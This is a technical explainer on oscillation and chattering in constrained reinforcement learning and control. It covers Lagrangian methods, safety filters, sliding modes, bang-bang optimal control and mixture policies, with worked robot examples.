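# Why learned policies oscillate at constraint boundaries, and whether switching control prevents it

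## Limits, penalties and the kinds of oscillation

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. At each time step the agent observes the current state (for example, a robot's joint angles, speed and distance from nearby objects), takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy, written π, is the rule that picks an action in each state. In current practice the policy is usually a neural network, and it may be random, giving each action a probability. Training alternates between running the policy to collect experience and adjusting the network to make actions that led to more reward more likely. Each adjustment is a training update, and a training run can contain thousands of them.

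Most real tasks also have limits. A robot arm must not exceed a certain torque, a chemical reactor must stay below a certain temperature, and a delivery robot may bump into things only occasionally. Agents trained under such limits often fail to settle. The collision rate repeatedly rises above the limit and falls below it during training, or a finished policy switches a motor back and forth whenever the machine nears the forbidden region. Thermostats and relays can behave similarly, and control engineers have standard remedies that restrict when a controller may switch, including hysteresis (separate thresholds for switching one way and switching back) and dwell time (a minimum wait between switches). Whether these remedies help a learned policy depends on what is oscillating and over what timescale, and the literature is often imprecise about both.

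### Reward, cost and the cost limit

The return of one run is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards discounted: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. J(π) stands for the expected return, the average over all the runs that policy π can produce. To express a limit, designers add a second signal, the cost, which might be 1 on every step in which the robot touches a hazard and 0 otherwise. Costs add up over a run just as rewards do, and J_C(π) is their expected total. A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, is then the problem

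maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where d is the cost limit. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.) Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace the framework to Eitan Altman's 1999 book and treat it as the standard formulation of safe reinforcement learning.

The constraint applies to average cost. Suppose each step of contact with a hazard costs 1, there is no discounting, and the limit is 25. A policy that avoids contact in nine episodes out of ten and spends 200 steps in contact in the tenth has an average cost of 20, so it meets the limit. That may be acceptable for wear and tear, but not for a reactor. Using a maximum-temperature example, *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) notes that the CMDP version leaves individual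 violations possible because it bounds only the expected cost over many episodes. Better optimisation doesn't rule these violations out. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) points out that even the optimal CMDP policy can produce single trajectories that break a limit meant for every state.

A state-by-state constraint is a stricter requirement. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, write it as g(s_t, a_t) ≤ 0 at every time step, where g is positive exactly when the state and action are unacceptable. They also list a requirement of intermediate strength, that the whole run stay safe with probability at least 1 − δ. Collision avoidance for cars is the usual example of the strict kind. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls that constraint "neither cumulative nor probabilistic", because it depends only on where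 the car is now. A budget can also be converted into a per-step rule. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the budget and time left in an episode to compute a limit on the next action's cost.

Oscillation is more serious under a state-by-state limit, where every crossing into a hazard is a violation, than under an average limit, which lets an agent cross in and out repeatedly as long as the total stays within budget.

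### Three ways to impose a limit

The oldest method is a fixed penalty, which designers subtract from the reward either in proportion to the cost (r − λc, with λ a constant) or as a lump sum once the agent passes a threshold. The penalty discourages the unwanted behaviour but does not rule it out. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a collision penalty of −100. The agent may still collide if it expects other rewards to outweigh the penalty, if the designer got the scale wrong, or if its estimates of future reward are poor in unfamiliar states. In theory there is a correct constant λ*, at which the penalised and constrained problems have the same solution, but it is hard to find. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained agents on eight simulated tasks with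 25 fixed values of λ between 0.1 and 10, using ten training runs for each value. The λ at which average cost met the limit differed between tasks and shifted when they changed the limit.

The second device is therefore a learned Lagrange multiplier, λ, which training raises when the measured average cost is above d and lowers when the cost is below. Kushwaha and colleagues interpret λ as the price of violating the constraint. This method does target the CMDP limit, but only for the average cost, and it is meant to reach that limit only eventually. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation page of a widely used software library, lists overshoot among the method's known problems. It also warns that a large starting value or learning rate for λ can depress reward, while a small one can leave the constraint violated.

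With this device, an average can conceal much worse runs, as results in *Saute RL* (2022) show. With an ordinary learned multiplier, a simulated car had a mean safety cost of 16.65, but one run in ten had a safety cost of 51 or more, and one in a hundred had 64 or more. A more elaborate multiplier rule lowered the mean to 13.72, which on its own would look like an improvement in safety, but the one-in-a-hundred figure rose to 83.

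A safety filter works on actions instead of on the training objective. The policy proposes an action, and the filter checks it against a model of the system and either passes it on or substitutes an acceptable one. The substitute is commonly the acceptable action that differs least from the proposal, as Kushwaha and Biron describe. Of the three devices, only the filter addresses every state directly. Its guarantee depends on how accurate the model is and on whether an acceptable action exists. The filter changes what the machine does but not what the policy proposes, so the policy can keep proposing a blocked action indefinitely. Designers also combine the devices, for instance by training a policy with a multiplier and deploying it behind a filter.

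### Training oscillation and run-time oscillation

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) give the standard example of training oscillation in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. They trained a simulated four-legged robot on a button-pressing task with a cost limit of 200 and a learned multiplier. Cost and multiplier rose and fell throughout training, a quarter of a cycle out of step with each other. When the cost was too high, the multiplier rose until the robot acted more cautiously and the cost fell, and the multiplier then fell until the cost rose again. Each point on these curves summarises whole episodes, and the policy changes between points, so the curves don't show whether the robot's legs moved smoothly within an episode.

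*Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (2026) gives an example of run-time oscillation. A humanoid robot must copy a reference motion that would carry its hand into a restricted region, but a filter keeps the hand out. The policy responds to the gap between the hand and the reference by reaching forward again, so the hand moves back and forth at the boundary. Because the policy is not being trained while this happens, the oscillation would be the same on a later run.

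Training oscillation happens across updates and run-time oscillation across time steps, so fixing one need not fix the other. A measure of one can also miss the other. Stooke and colleagues score a training run by adding up, over all its updates, the amount by which average cost exceeded the limit. A policy that reverses its motors on every time step, but whose average cost stays below d at every update, gets a perfect score. Kwak and Hwang (2026), in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, instead break a finished policy's actions down into frequencies and compute an average weighted towards the higher ones. That score does not measure what cost did during training. Their experiments also show that run-time oscillation can occur without a limit. Their baseline agents trained on ordinary reward-only tasks, with no multiplier or filter,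 and still produced strongly jittering actions. They attribute the jitter to networks that respond to a tiny change of state with a large change of action.

The converse case is easy to construct, though less well documented. Every policy produced during training could be a smooth function of the state, while the multiplier keeps moving training back and forth between a policy that drives through the hazards and one that drives around them. Smoothing the actions would not stop this oscillation.

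Researchers use "oscillation" for both, usually without saying which they mean. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mean the swings of cost and multiplier over training. Kwak and Hwang (2026) mean swings in the actions of a running policy. Zhang and colleagues list "policy inertia", a 2021 technique of Chen and colleagues, among methods for training stability that have reduced oscillations. Kwak and Hwang cite the same work for its account of over-sensitive actions at run time. A reader who relied on the first description might expect the technique to calm a swinging multiplier, rather than the "action oscillations" named in the work's title.

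### Chattering and its lookalikes

In control engineering, feedback means that a controller chooses its next input using measurements of what its earlier inputs did. A mode is one of several controllers or policies that a system switches between, and a switching surface is the set of states at which it switches. For example, a simple thermostat uses feedback by measuring the room temperature. It has a heating mode and an off mode, and its switching surface is the set temperature.

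Chattering is rapid, repeated switching at or near a switching surface. In the filtered systems studied in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (2023), the filter passes the policy's action while the system is slightly inside the boundary and corrects it when the next proposed action would cross the boundary. The correction moves the system back inside, the filter passes the policy's action again, and the cycle restarts within a few time steps. A jagged plot of actions is not enough to diagnose chattering, because at least three other things look similar.

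The most harmless kind of oscillation comes from exploration noise. Many training algorithms draw each action at random around a central value so that the agent tries new things. The resulting jitter appears everywhere in the state space, not only near a boundary. It disappears when the policy always uses the central value, whereas chattering at a surface remains.

A slow limit cycle is a steady, repeating swing whose period comes from the system's own inertia and delays. A room with heavy radiators overshoots its set temperature, cools, undershoots and warms again over perhaps half an hour, and checking the thermometer twice as often would barely change that period. Chattering in a digitally controlled system, by contrast, typically speeds up when the controller acts more often, because the controller's time step limits the switching rate. Changing how often the controller acts therefore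 helps tell the two apart. The border isn't sharp, since a limit cycle around a switching surface is chattering if the delay is short enough, but the test is useful because the remedies differ. For example, forcing the radiator's controller to wait longer between switches would make the temperature swing larger.

Alternation can also be useful. Suppose one route has a constraint cost of 0, a faster one has a cost of 50, and the limit is an average of 25. Taking the fast route on half of all runs meets the limit exactly and earns more reward than never taking it. Kushwaha and colleagues report Altman's result that an optimal CMDP policy may have to be random for this sort of reason. This complicates the noise test above, because removing the randomness from such a policy makes it take the same route every time, which either breaks the limit or gives up reward. Any device that suppresses switching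 without regard to the average has the same problem.

Frequency measurements help diagnose oscillation but aren't conclusive. *Athena-WBC* (2026), a study of humanoid control, treats action energy between 8 and 25 hertz as jitter. A policy trained without smoothness penalties had a high-frequency ratio of 0.063, against 0.009 for the baseline. The higher ratio shows that the actions vary fast, but not whether the variation occurs at a switching surface. A spectrum alone also can't separate chattering from noise.

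### Damage to limits, hardware, reward and proofs

Training oscillation breaks limits because during each upswing the agent runs a policy whose average cost is too high. These violations hurt nobody in a simulator, but on a real machine they mean real collisions. Even in simulation, the oscillation makes it uncertain which policy will remain when training stops. Run-time chattering can break limits by undermining the filter meant to enforce them. As *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* explains, the filter's guarantee depends on a model of the system and a bound on the model's error, and engineers may never have checked either against inputs that change so fast.

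Oscillation also harms hardware. Kwak and Hwang cite shortened component life and excessive wear, and *Empowering Multi-Robot Cooperation via Sequential World Models* (2025) adds mechanical impacts and less stable execution. Smoothing has mixed effects on task performance. When Kwak and Hwang added smoothing penalties to the training of a simulated robot arm, its average distance from the target fell from 0.90 to 0.62 centimetres. On a hopping robot, the same method cut their roughness score by 89.5 per cent, but average return fell from 2,902 to 2,691. They attribute this to too much smoothing where the task needs quick changes of action. *Athena-WBC* likewise found that smoothness penalties in the reward could impair tracking.

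Oscillation also undermines mathematical safety arguments, many of which assume that nothing changes too abruptly. The usual form of the assumption is a Lipschitz condition: the output may change by at most a constant L times the change in the input. Kushwaha and Biron describe a 2017 method by Berkenkamp and colleagues in which the policy's own constant appears in the safety check. The method uses a function V, something like the system's energy, and examines it on a grid of states with spacing τ. At each grid point that counts as safe, V must fall over one step by more than

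(L_V · L_f · (L_π + 1) + L_V) · τ,

where L_V, L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of V, of the system's dynamics and of the policy. The more steeply the policy varies, the larger the fall it must achieve, or the finer the grid has to be. A policy that jumps from one action to its opposite at a switching surface has no finite L_π, and then no grid is fine enough for the check to succeed.

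## How a penalty threshold becomes a switching surface

A penalty can make a policy jump from one action to its opposite at the edge of a forbidden region. Suppose a robot is at position x metres on a straight rail, and its action sets its velocity between −1 and +1 metres per second. Its reward per second rises by 1 for every metre further right, so without a limit the best policy drives right at full speed. Now suppose positions above x = 0 are forbidden, and the designers subtract λ per second for every metre of overshoot. Moving a metre further right still changes the reward per second by +1 below the limit, but changes it by 1 − λ above the limit. When λ = 0.5, the change above the limit is positive, and the best policy drives straight through. When λ = 3, the change is −2, so the best policy drives right from every point below 0 and left from every point above it, which makes x = 0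 a switching surface.

The reversal appears only when the penalty is steeper than the reward. *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025) cites a general version of this condition, that the penalised problem has the same solution as the constrained one if the penalty factor exceeds the largest Lagrange multiplier, which on the rail is 1. Any λ above 1 gives the same best action, so the robot turns back at full speed whether λ is 1.1 or 100. However, the same paper warns that an excessively large factor can make training numerically unstable.

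In a CMDP, the cost limit d applies to an average, so it does not correspond to any location in the state space. Within a single run, the multiplier is constant and acts like the fixed penalty on the rail, so the switching surface forms at the edge of the region where cost accrues.

### The robot at the limit, step by step

At exactly x = 0 the best action is to stand still, since that position earns the most net reward. But a controller that observes the robot only at intervals will almost never find it at exactly 0. The simplest policy that reverses at the limit sets the speed to +1 at or below 0 and to −1 above it. *Discontinuous Dynamical Systems* (Cortés, 2009) uses this rule as an introductory example. In the table, the controller observes the position every 0.05 seconds and keeps its action until the next observation. The table shows the robot arriving from the left, first with up-to-date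 observations and then with observations that are one step old.

| Time (s) | No delay: position | No delay: speed | One step of delay: position | Position the policy uses | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | −0.03 | +1 | −0.03 | −0.08 | +1 |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | −1 | 0.02 | −0.03 | +1 |
| 0.10 | −0.03 | +1 | 0.07 | 0.02 | −1 |
| 0.15 | 0.02 | −1 | 0.02 | 0.07 | −1 |
| 0.20 | −0.03 | +1 | −0.03 | 0.02 | −1 |
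| 0.25 | 0.02 | −1 | −0.08 | −0.03 | +1 |
| 0.30 | −0.03 | +1 | −0.03 | −0.08 | +1 |

Without delay, the robot alternates between −0.03 and 0.02 metres. The band is 0.05 metres wide and the cycle takes 0.1 seconds, so the robot breaks the limit ten times a second. A different starting point would shift the band but not change its width. With one step of delay, the robot reaches 0.07 before it turns back and −0.08 before it turns again. The band widens to 0.15 metres and the cycle lengthens to 0.3 seconds, so violations are less frequent but deeper. Each further step of delay adds 0.1 metres to the band and 0.2 seconds to the cycle.

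In real machines, the main source of delay is often the actuator, such as a motor, according to *The Bode Plots for Sliding-Mode Control Design* (2025). The paper treats the time a modern digital controller needs to measure and compute as usually negligible. A motor that carries out each command one step late would produce the same cycle as the late observation in the table.

This example involves no randomness and no outside disturbance. *Implicit discretization of PID-like sliding-mode control with third-order output accuracy* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of chattering, following definitions by Andritsch and colleagues. Discretization chattering, the kind the rail robot shows, occurs when a loop that would settle in continuous time fails to settle under a digital controller, even with no disturbance. Disturbance chattering is what outside disturbances add, and sampling makes some of it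 unavoidable.

The width of the band depends on how far the robot can travel between observations. *Robust Constrained Optimization via Sliding Mode Control* (2026) derives the same relationship for a different switching system, where chattering amplitude grows with the sampling time multiplied by the strength of the switching action. Halving the interval between observations on the rail halves the width of the band and doubles the switching rate. The band never quite disappears, because a sampled system can only stay in a thin layer around the surface (*On the Control Effort in Output Feedback Sliding Mode Control*, 2019).

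A neural network's output is normally continuous, so a trained policy would have a steep ramp at the limit instead of a jump. The difference matters little if the robot crosses the whole ramp within one time step.

### Sliding modes and Filippov's average

As the sampling interval shrinks towards zero, the robot seems to stand still at the limit, even though its speed is always +1 or −1. An ordinary differential equation can't describe this motion. Cortés explains why, using a robot that starts at exactly 0. The rule gives it a speed of +1, so a moment later it is above 0, where the rule gives it a speed of −1. A smooth motion cannot have both speeds at the same instant.

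The Soviet mathematician Aleksei Filippov solved this problem by assigning each point a set of velocities instead of just one. The set contains the velocities that the rule prescribes arbitrarily close to the point, along with all their weighted averages. Away from the surface, the set contains only one velocity. At x = 0, it is the interval from −1 to +1, which includes 0, so the robot can stay still. Starting from x = 2, Filippov's solution moves left for two seconds and then remains at 0. Motion that stays on a switching surface is called a sliding mode.

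In more dimensions, the state can move along the surface while it slides. Let f^L be the velocity on the left of the surface and f^R the velocity on the right, and let a subscript 1 mark the component that points across the surface. Simpson (2021), in *On the stability of boundary equilibria in Filippov systems*, gives the sliding velocity as

f^S = (f₁^L · f^R − f₁^R · f^L) / (f₁^L − f₁^R).

A system that switches rapidly between two velocities at a surface moves along it at the one weighted average of the two in which the motion across the surface cancels. Suppose a floor robot moves at (1, 2) on the permitted side of a boundary and at (−3, 0) on the forbidden side, where the first number is its velocity across the boundary. The motion across cancels only if the robot spends three quarters of its time on the permitted side and one quarter on the forbidden side, which leaves a velocity of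 (0, 1.5) along the boundary. The robot's average motion is smooth, but it is a tiny distance over the boundary a quarter of the time.

Filippov's average can describe real physical behavior. Cortés applies it to a brick sliding down a ramp, where friction always acts against the motion and therefore jumps when the velocity changes sign. If the friction coefficient is larger than the tangent of the ramp's angle, a real brick stops and stays stopped, as it does in Filippov's solution but not in any classical one.

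The average can still be misleading about effort. *Discontinuous integro-differential equations and sliding mode control* (2025) describes another standard tool, the equivalent control, which is the action that would hold the state on the surface if the controller could apply it steadily. On the rail it is 0, and the robot's position is the same whether it stands still or chatters infinitely fast. But if the motor drains the battery at a rate of a², where a is the action, standing still drains nothing, while chattering between −1 and +1 drains it at the full rate of 1. Heat and wear can behave the same way, so a policy that holds the right average position may still damage the machine.

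### Attracting and repelling surfaces

Simpson classifies surfaces by the direction of motion on each side. If the motion is in the same direction on both sides, the state crosses the surface. If the motion on both sides is towards the surface, the surface is attracting, and the state can only reach it and slide along it. The limit on the rail is attracting, so the robot chatters there even without noise.

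If the state moves away from the surface on both sides, the surface is repelling. Reversing the signs in the rail example gives speed +1 above 0 and −1 below. Cortés shows that a robot at exactly 0 can then leave to the right, leave to the left or stay forever. In practice it will leave, since any small displacement starts it moving.

A penalty can also create a repelling surface. Suppose the penalty is a flat 30 per second anywhere past the limit at x = 0, regardless of depth, and later reward is discounted at about 10 per cent per second. A robot slightly over the limit does best to back out, but one far over does better to keep going, because the way back is long and the reward ahead will eventually exceed the penalty. With these numbers, the two options are equally good at x ≈ 6.9 metres, so the best policy has a repelling surface there and an attracting one at the limit.

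Obstacles also produce repelling surfaces, which training cannot remove. Sontag, in *Stability and Stabilization*, gives the example of a dog that wants to reach a cat on the other side of a wall. The dog should go left from some positions and right from others, and its choice has to jump somewhere between them. Sontag traces this to a theorem of John Milnor, which says that a smooth rule can bring every starting point to the same target only if the region of starting points has the same basic shape as ordinary space without holes. A region with an obstacle in it does not have that shape.

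Near a repelling surface, measurement errors can cause oscillation. In another of Sontag's examples, a point on a circle must travel to the bottom. It moves clockwise from the right half and anticlockwise from the left half, so the top is a repelling point. If the point is just left of the top but the sensor places it on the right, the rule sends it clockwise, back up to the top. If the sensor keeps placing it on the wrong side, the point oscillates around the top and never gets down. *N-dimensional Convex Obstacle Avoidance using Hybrid Feedback Control (Extended version)* (2024) describes the same hazard in a robot that alternates between heading for its target and going round an obstacle. Noise can make the robot switch repeatedly between these modes without moving. *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (2026) notes a similar risk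 in using a single threshold to switch between a learned controller and a conventional one.

Chattering at a repelling surface eventually ends, whereas an attracting surface holds the robot indefinitely. If the sensor error never exceeds 0.01 metres, the robot escapes a repelling surface once it is further away than that, and random errors will sooner or later let it get that far. In a simulator, engineers can tell the two apart by turning off the sensor noise, which stops the oscillation only at a repelling surface.

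### Why the best action is so often an extreme one

The rail robot always travelled at full speed, in one direction or the other. A theorem by another Soviet mathematician, Lev Pontryagin, explains why this is common. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, apply it to reinforcement learning. They consider a system whose state s changes at the rate

ds/dt = f(s) + g(s)·a,

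where the action a lies between −1 and 1. This form is called affine in the action: doubling a doubles its effect. The aim is to maximise the total over time of r(s) − c(a), where r is the reward for the state and c is the cost of acting.

Pontryagin's principle introduces a costate, p, which measures how much the best achievable future return would change if the state changed slightly. At every moment, the best action must maximise the Hamiltonian

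H = r(s) − c(a) + p·(f(s) + g(s)·a).

Only two terms contain the action, so the best a is whichever value maximises σa − c(a), where σ = p·g(s). *Geometric Optimal Control and Applications to Aerospace* (2017) calls this quantity σ the switching function. It is the benefit of pushing slightly harder in the positive direction. The answer depends on what acting costs:

| Cost of acting, c(a) | Best action | Result |
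|---|---|---|
| None | +1 if σ > 0, −1 if σ < 0 | Bang-bang |
| \|a\| | 0 if σ is between −1 and 1, otherwise the extreme with the sign of σ | Bang-off-bang |
| a² | σ/2, capped at −1 and +1 | Generally smooth |

With no cost of acting, σa is a straight line in a, so its highest point over an interval is at one end. The absolute-value cost puts a kink in the line at 0, so the highest point can also be there, with the control off. Only the quadratic cost curves the line so that its peak can fall anywhere in between. *Maximum Hands-Off Control* (2014) proves a related result, that adding a quadratic term to an absolute-value cost turns a control that jumps into one that varies continuously with time.

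A state penalty affects the action through the costate. On the rail, p is positive below the limit and negative above it, so σ changes sign at x = 0 and the action reverses there. A machine with inertia has to reverse earlier. For example, suppose a cart's action sets its acceleration, between −1 and +1, and the cart must reach the limit at x = 0 as quickly as possible and stop there. From speed v, it needs a distance of v²/2 to stop, so it should accelerate fully until x = −v²/2 and then switch once to full braking. The switching surface is the curve x = −v²/2, which lies inside the permitted region.

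Small errors in that curve have very different effects depending on their direction. If a learned policy starts to brake too late, at x = −v²/4, the cart stops beyond the limit, at v²/4. If it starts too early, at x = −v², it switches as if the brakes were half as strong. Full braking then slows the cart so quickly that it returns to the accelerating side of the curve, and acceleration carries it back to the braking side. The curve is attracting, and the cart chatters all the way to the limit, spending three quarters of the time braking and one quarter accelerating. This averages to half braking, which a smooth policy could have applied directly. A policy that brakes too early can thus chatter even though the correct policy would switch only once.

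### Singular arcs and Fuller's problem

The principle does not determine the action when σ is exactly 0, because every action then has the same Hamiltonian. If σ stays at 0 over an interval, that part of the motion is a singular arc. Standing still at the limit on the rail is an example, since neither direction is better.

To find the action a on a singular arc, mathematicians differentiate σ with respect to time until a appears. *Geometric Optimal Control and Applications to Aerospace* defines the arc's order as q if a first appears in the 2q-th derivative. For example, suppose the reward is −x², which is highest at x = 0. If the action sets the speed, it first appears in the second derivative of σ, so the order is one. The machine can then drive to 0 at full speed and stop there.

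If the action sets the acceleration instead, the problem becomes the one studied by A. T. Fuller. With position x, velocity y and costates p₁ and p₂, the switching function is p₂. Its successive derivatives are −p₁, −2x, −2y and −2a. The action first appears in the fourth, so the singular arc has order two. The optimal motion then cannot join full acceleration or braking directly to the singular arc. As *Planar tilting maneuver of a spacecraft* (2015) explains, the control must instead switch infinitely often as the motion approaches the arc.

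A symmetry allows infinitely many switches to fit into a finite time. *Finsler and sub-Finsler geodesics with chattering* (2025) shows that if one optimal path starts from position x₀ and velocity y₀, another path of the same shape starts from k²x₀ and ky₀, for any positive k. Each swing is therefore a smaller copy of the previous one. The times between switches shrink by a constant ratio, so they add up to a finite total, just as 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 2. Switching infinitely often in a finite time is called Zeno behaviour, and here it is the optimal solution. *Optimal multi-parameter control of trapped active matter* (2026) describes how controllers for microscopic systems "dither" between extremes to imitate an intermediate control.

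A limit on the state can produce the same effect in problems that would otherwise have only a few switches. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Chattering Phenomena in Time-Optimal Control for High-Order Chain-of-Integrator Systems*, study how to move a machine from one state to another in the shortest time when its position, speed, acceleration and so on all have limits. In the fourth-order version, the action sets the snap, which is the rate of change of jerk, itself the rate of change of acceleration. They proved that a motion with infinitely many switches can be faster than an S-shaped motion with as few switches as possible, which engineers had long assumed was the fastest. In the optimal motion, the speed rises until it touches its limit, dips slightly, and touches it again, infinitely many times in a finite period, before the machine settles at its top speed. Each interval between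 touches is about 0.166 times as long as the one before. Such chattering cannot occur in problems of third order or lower, or in fourth-order problems without a speed limit.

Without limits on the state, the costate varies continuously and the number of switches has an upper bound. In the proof, that bound is lost because the costate can jump each time the state touches a limit, and these jumps can repeat.

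This theorem is good evidence that a constraint can make oscillation optimal, but the oscillation differs from the rail robot's in two ways. It never breaks the limit, since the speed only touches it from below. It also dies out quickly. By the fourth touch, the jerk at contact is less than half a per cent of its value at the first. A digital controller would carry out only a few of the switches before the intervals between them became shorter than its time step. Seyde and colleagues point out that infinitely many switches can't occur in the simulators used for reinforcement learning, because these advance in a finite number of steps.

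### Two-valued policies on benchmark tasks

Pontryagin's argument applies to optimal solutions in continuous time, with known dynamics and, in its simplest form, no randomness. Experiments are needed to establish whether it also describes trained policies, and Seyde and colleagues ran the best-known test in 2021. The usual policy for continuous actions draws each action from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), so any value is possible. They replaced it with a policy that could choose only the minimum or maximum for each motor. They trained both kinds on simulated robots in the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of tasks, using four quite different algorithms: PPO, SAC, MPO and DreamerV2, which learns from camera images.

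The two-valued policies generally matched the Gaussian ones, with exceptions including SAC on the cartpole tasks, where a cart must balance a pole, and DreamerV2 on a task in which a robot finger spins an object. The Gaussian policies also mostly chose extreme actions, especially on the finger task and with the walking and four-legged robots. This fits the theory, since six of the eight tasks that Seyde and colleagues list have no action penalty. The cartpole swing-up task does have one, and the Gaussian policy used extreme actions to swing the pole up, then near-zero actions to balance it. The two-valued policy could also balance the pole, but it kept incurring the penalty because it had no small actions to choose.

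Equal scores could also be due to exploration. A two-valued policy always acts at full strength, so it explores more widely during training, which might hide a worse final policy. To check, Seyde and colleagues trained new policies to imitate a finished Gaussian policy instead of learning from reward. The two-valued imitators did well on every task except the humanoid one. So converting the original policy's actions to extremes usually hurt performance little, which suggests that most of those actions were already near the extremes or that their exact size didn't matter.

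Seyde and colleagues suggest that a robot's mass and joints smooth out abrupt inputs, which would explain why their two-valued policies coped with sensor noise and delay about as well as the Gaussian ones. That smoothing may not be enough near a constraint, because a one-centimetre wobble that doesn't stop a robot from walking could still carry it into a forbidden region a centimetre away.

Penalties on the size of actions, and on changes from one action to the next, made a four-legged robot's actions smaller and smoother, but they improved its robustness only slightly and lowered its score on the original task. When rewards were rare, a size penalty could stop Gaussian policies from learning the task at all. They reduced the penalty by barely moving and ended with a return of zero. The two-valued policies solved the same tasks because they could not reduce the penalty by choosing smaller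 actions.

### Extreme and jittery actions since 2025

More recent measurements show that extreme actions are common but far from universal. *Direction-Conditioned Policies via Compositional Subgoal Scoring for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports how often trained policies' actions exceeded 95 per cent of the maximum on nine simulated tasks. When a humanoid walked through a maze, the share was 0.7 per cent with one training method and 92.3 per cent with another. The robot and the maze were the same, so the optimal solution alone cannot explain the difference, and the training method must also matter.

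*Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025) describes one way training can produce extreme actions. Many policies end with a tanh function, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. If the learning rate is too high, large updates can push the network into the flat ends of this function, where nearly every output is close to −1 or 1. With the network saturated in this way, the aircraft controller reacted violently to small errors. But the same experiments produced switching actions even when the network was well away from the flat ends, so saturation was not the only cause.

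A test on the braking problem shows that where a policy switches matters more than whether it uses extreme actions. Shamass (2026), in *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC*, trained policies to bring a cart to rest near a target as fast as possible, with a decision every 0.05 seconds. The optimal policy always uses full thrust, in one direction or the other. Ordinary SAC scored an average of −31.6 over ten training runs, close to the optimum of −30.3, although only 32 per cent of its actions were above 90 per cent of full thrust. Shamass then added a term to the training objective that pushed actions towards the extremes. This raised the share to 99 per cent, but the policies had not learned when to reverse thrust, so the score fell to −195.5 and the cart reached the target in only 2 per cent of attempts.

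*Selective Growing Q-Networks (SGQN)* (2026) builds on the results of Seyde and colleagues with a method that starts from two-valued, extreme actions and adds finer ones only where the agent's estimates of future reward suggest that precision is worthwhile.

Jitter is also still common, and it can help the agent earn more reward. *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning tends to exploit high-frequency signals in this way, which fits the trade-off between smoothness and tracking in *Athena-WBC*.

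However, much of this jitter probably has nothing to do with a switching surface. *Tune to Learn* (2026) examined policies trained in simulation and transferred to real robots. Jitter caused failures in 21.8 per cent of the tested settings when the policy issued 100 commands per second, and in 5.0 per cent when it issued 10. The paper's explanation is that the joints have time to settle between slower commands, so the policy has less chance to react to passing disturbances and amplify them. On the rail, by contrast, slower decisions would have made the swings larger. The comparison isn't exact, because those swings would also be slower and might no longer count as jitter.

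The evidence that trained policies favour extreme actions comes mainly from robots rewarded for walking, reaching or balancing, and nearly all of these tasks lack a cost limit. The proof that limits can cause chattering concerns exact solutions, not trained policies. The claim that a learned policy will reverse sharply at the edge of a costly region is therefore an inference from the two together. It is plausible where the reward doesn't penalise actions and the penalty at the edge is steep, and weaker where the reward includes a quadratic penalty on actions. A direct test would plot a finished policy's actions against the robot's distance from the edge, with exploration and sensor noise turned off, then repeat the run with twice as many decisions per second. If the policy is chattering at an attracting surface, as the rail robot does, and the delay is a fixed number of time steps, the band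 in which the robot oscillates should be half as wide in the second run.

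## When the best behaviour is a mixture of policies

The rail robot chattered because a steep penalty began at a particular place. A limit on average cost can cause oscillation for a different reason. The best behaviour under such a limit may be a mixture of several policies, and a learner that can adopt only one at a time will keep switching between them. Tuning can make the switching slower or gentler, but the tie between policies that causes it is inherent in the task.

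### Why a limit can call for randomness

Without a constraint, a decision problem with finitely many states and actions always has a deterministic optimal policy, meaning one that always picks the same action in a given state. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post on results from Altman's book and related work, uses a two-state example to show that a constraint can change this. Each run starts on the left or right, and only the first step counts. An agent on the right earns one point of reward and one point of safety. An agent on the left can stay there and earn nothing, or move right, which earns a point of reward but loses a point of safety. The average safety score must not fall below zero.

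Suppose 80 per cent of runs start on the left. An agent that always moves right has an average safety score of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, which breaks the limit. An agent that always stays meets the limit with an average reward of 0.2. But an agent that moves right in a random quarter of the runs that start on the left has an average safety score of zero and an average reward of 0.4.

If we plot each policy as a point, with its average cost on one axis and its average reward on the other, the points fill a polygon whose corners are all deterministic policies. Maximising reward, or reward minus a fixed multiple of cost, always leads to a corner, or to a whole edge if two corners tie. A cost limit cuts the polygon along a straight line, and the best remaining point is usually partway along an edge between two deterministic policies.

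The mixture can be simple. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that an agent with K limits on long-run average cost never needs to randomise in more than K states. With a single limit, a fixed rota does as well as randomising. González-Hernández and Villarreal (2009), in *Optimal policies for constrained average-cost Markov decision processes*, show that a mixture of at most K + 1 deterministic policies is enough for K limits. Altman, in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, gives a linear program that finds the best mixture.

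A learner can't use the multiplier λ to select a point partway along an edge. At the optimal value λ*, the two corner policies and everything between them score the same. If λ is slightly lower, the less cautious corner policy scores highest, and if it is slightly higher, the more cautious one does. A learner that always adopts the best policy for the current λ therefore jumps between the corners.

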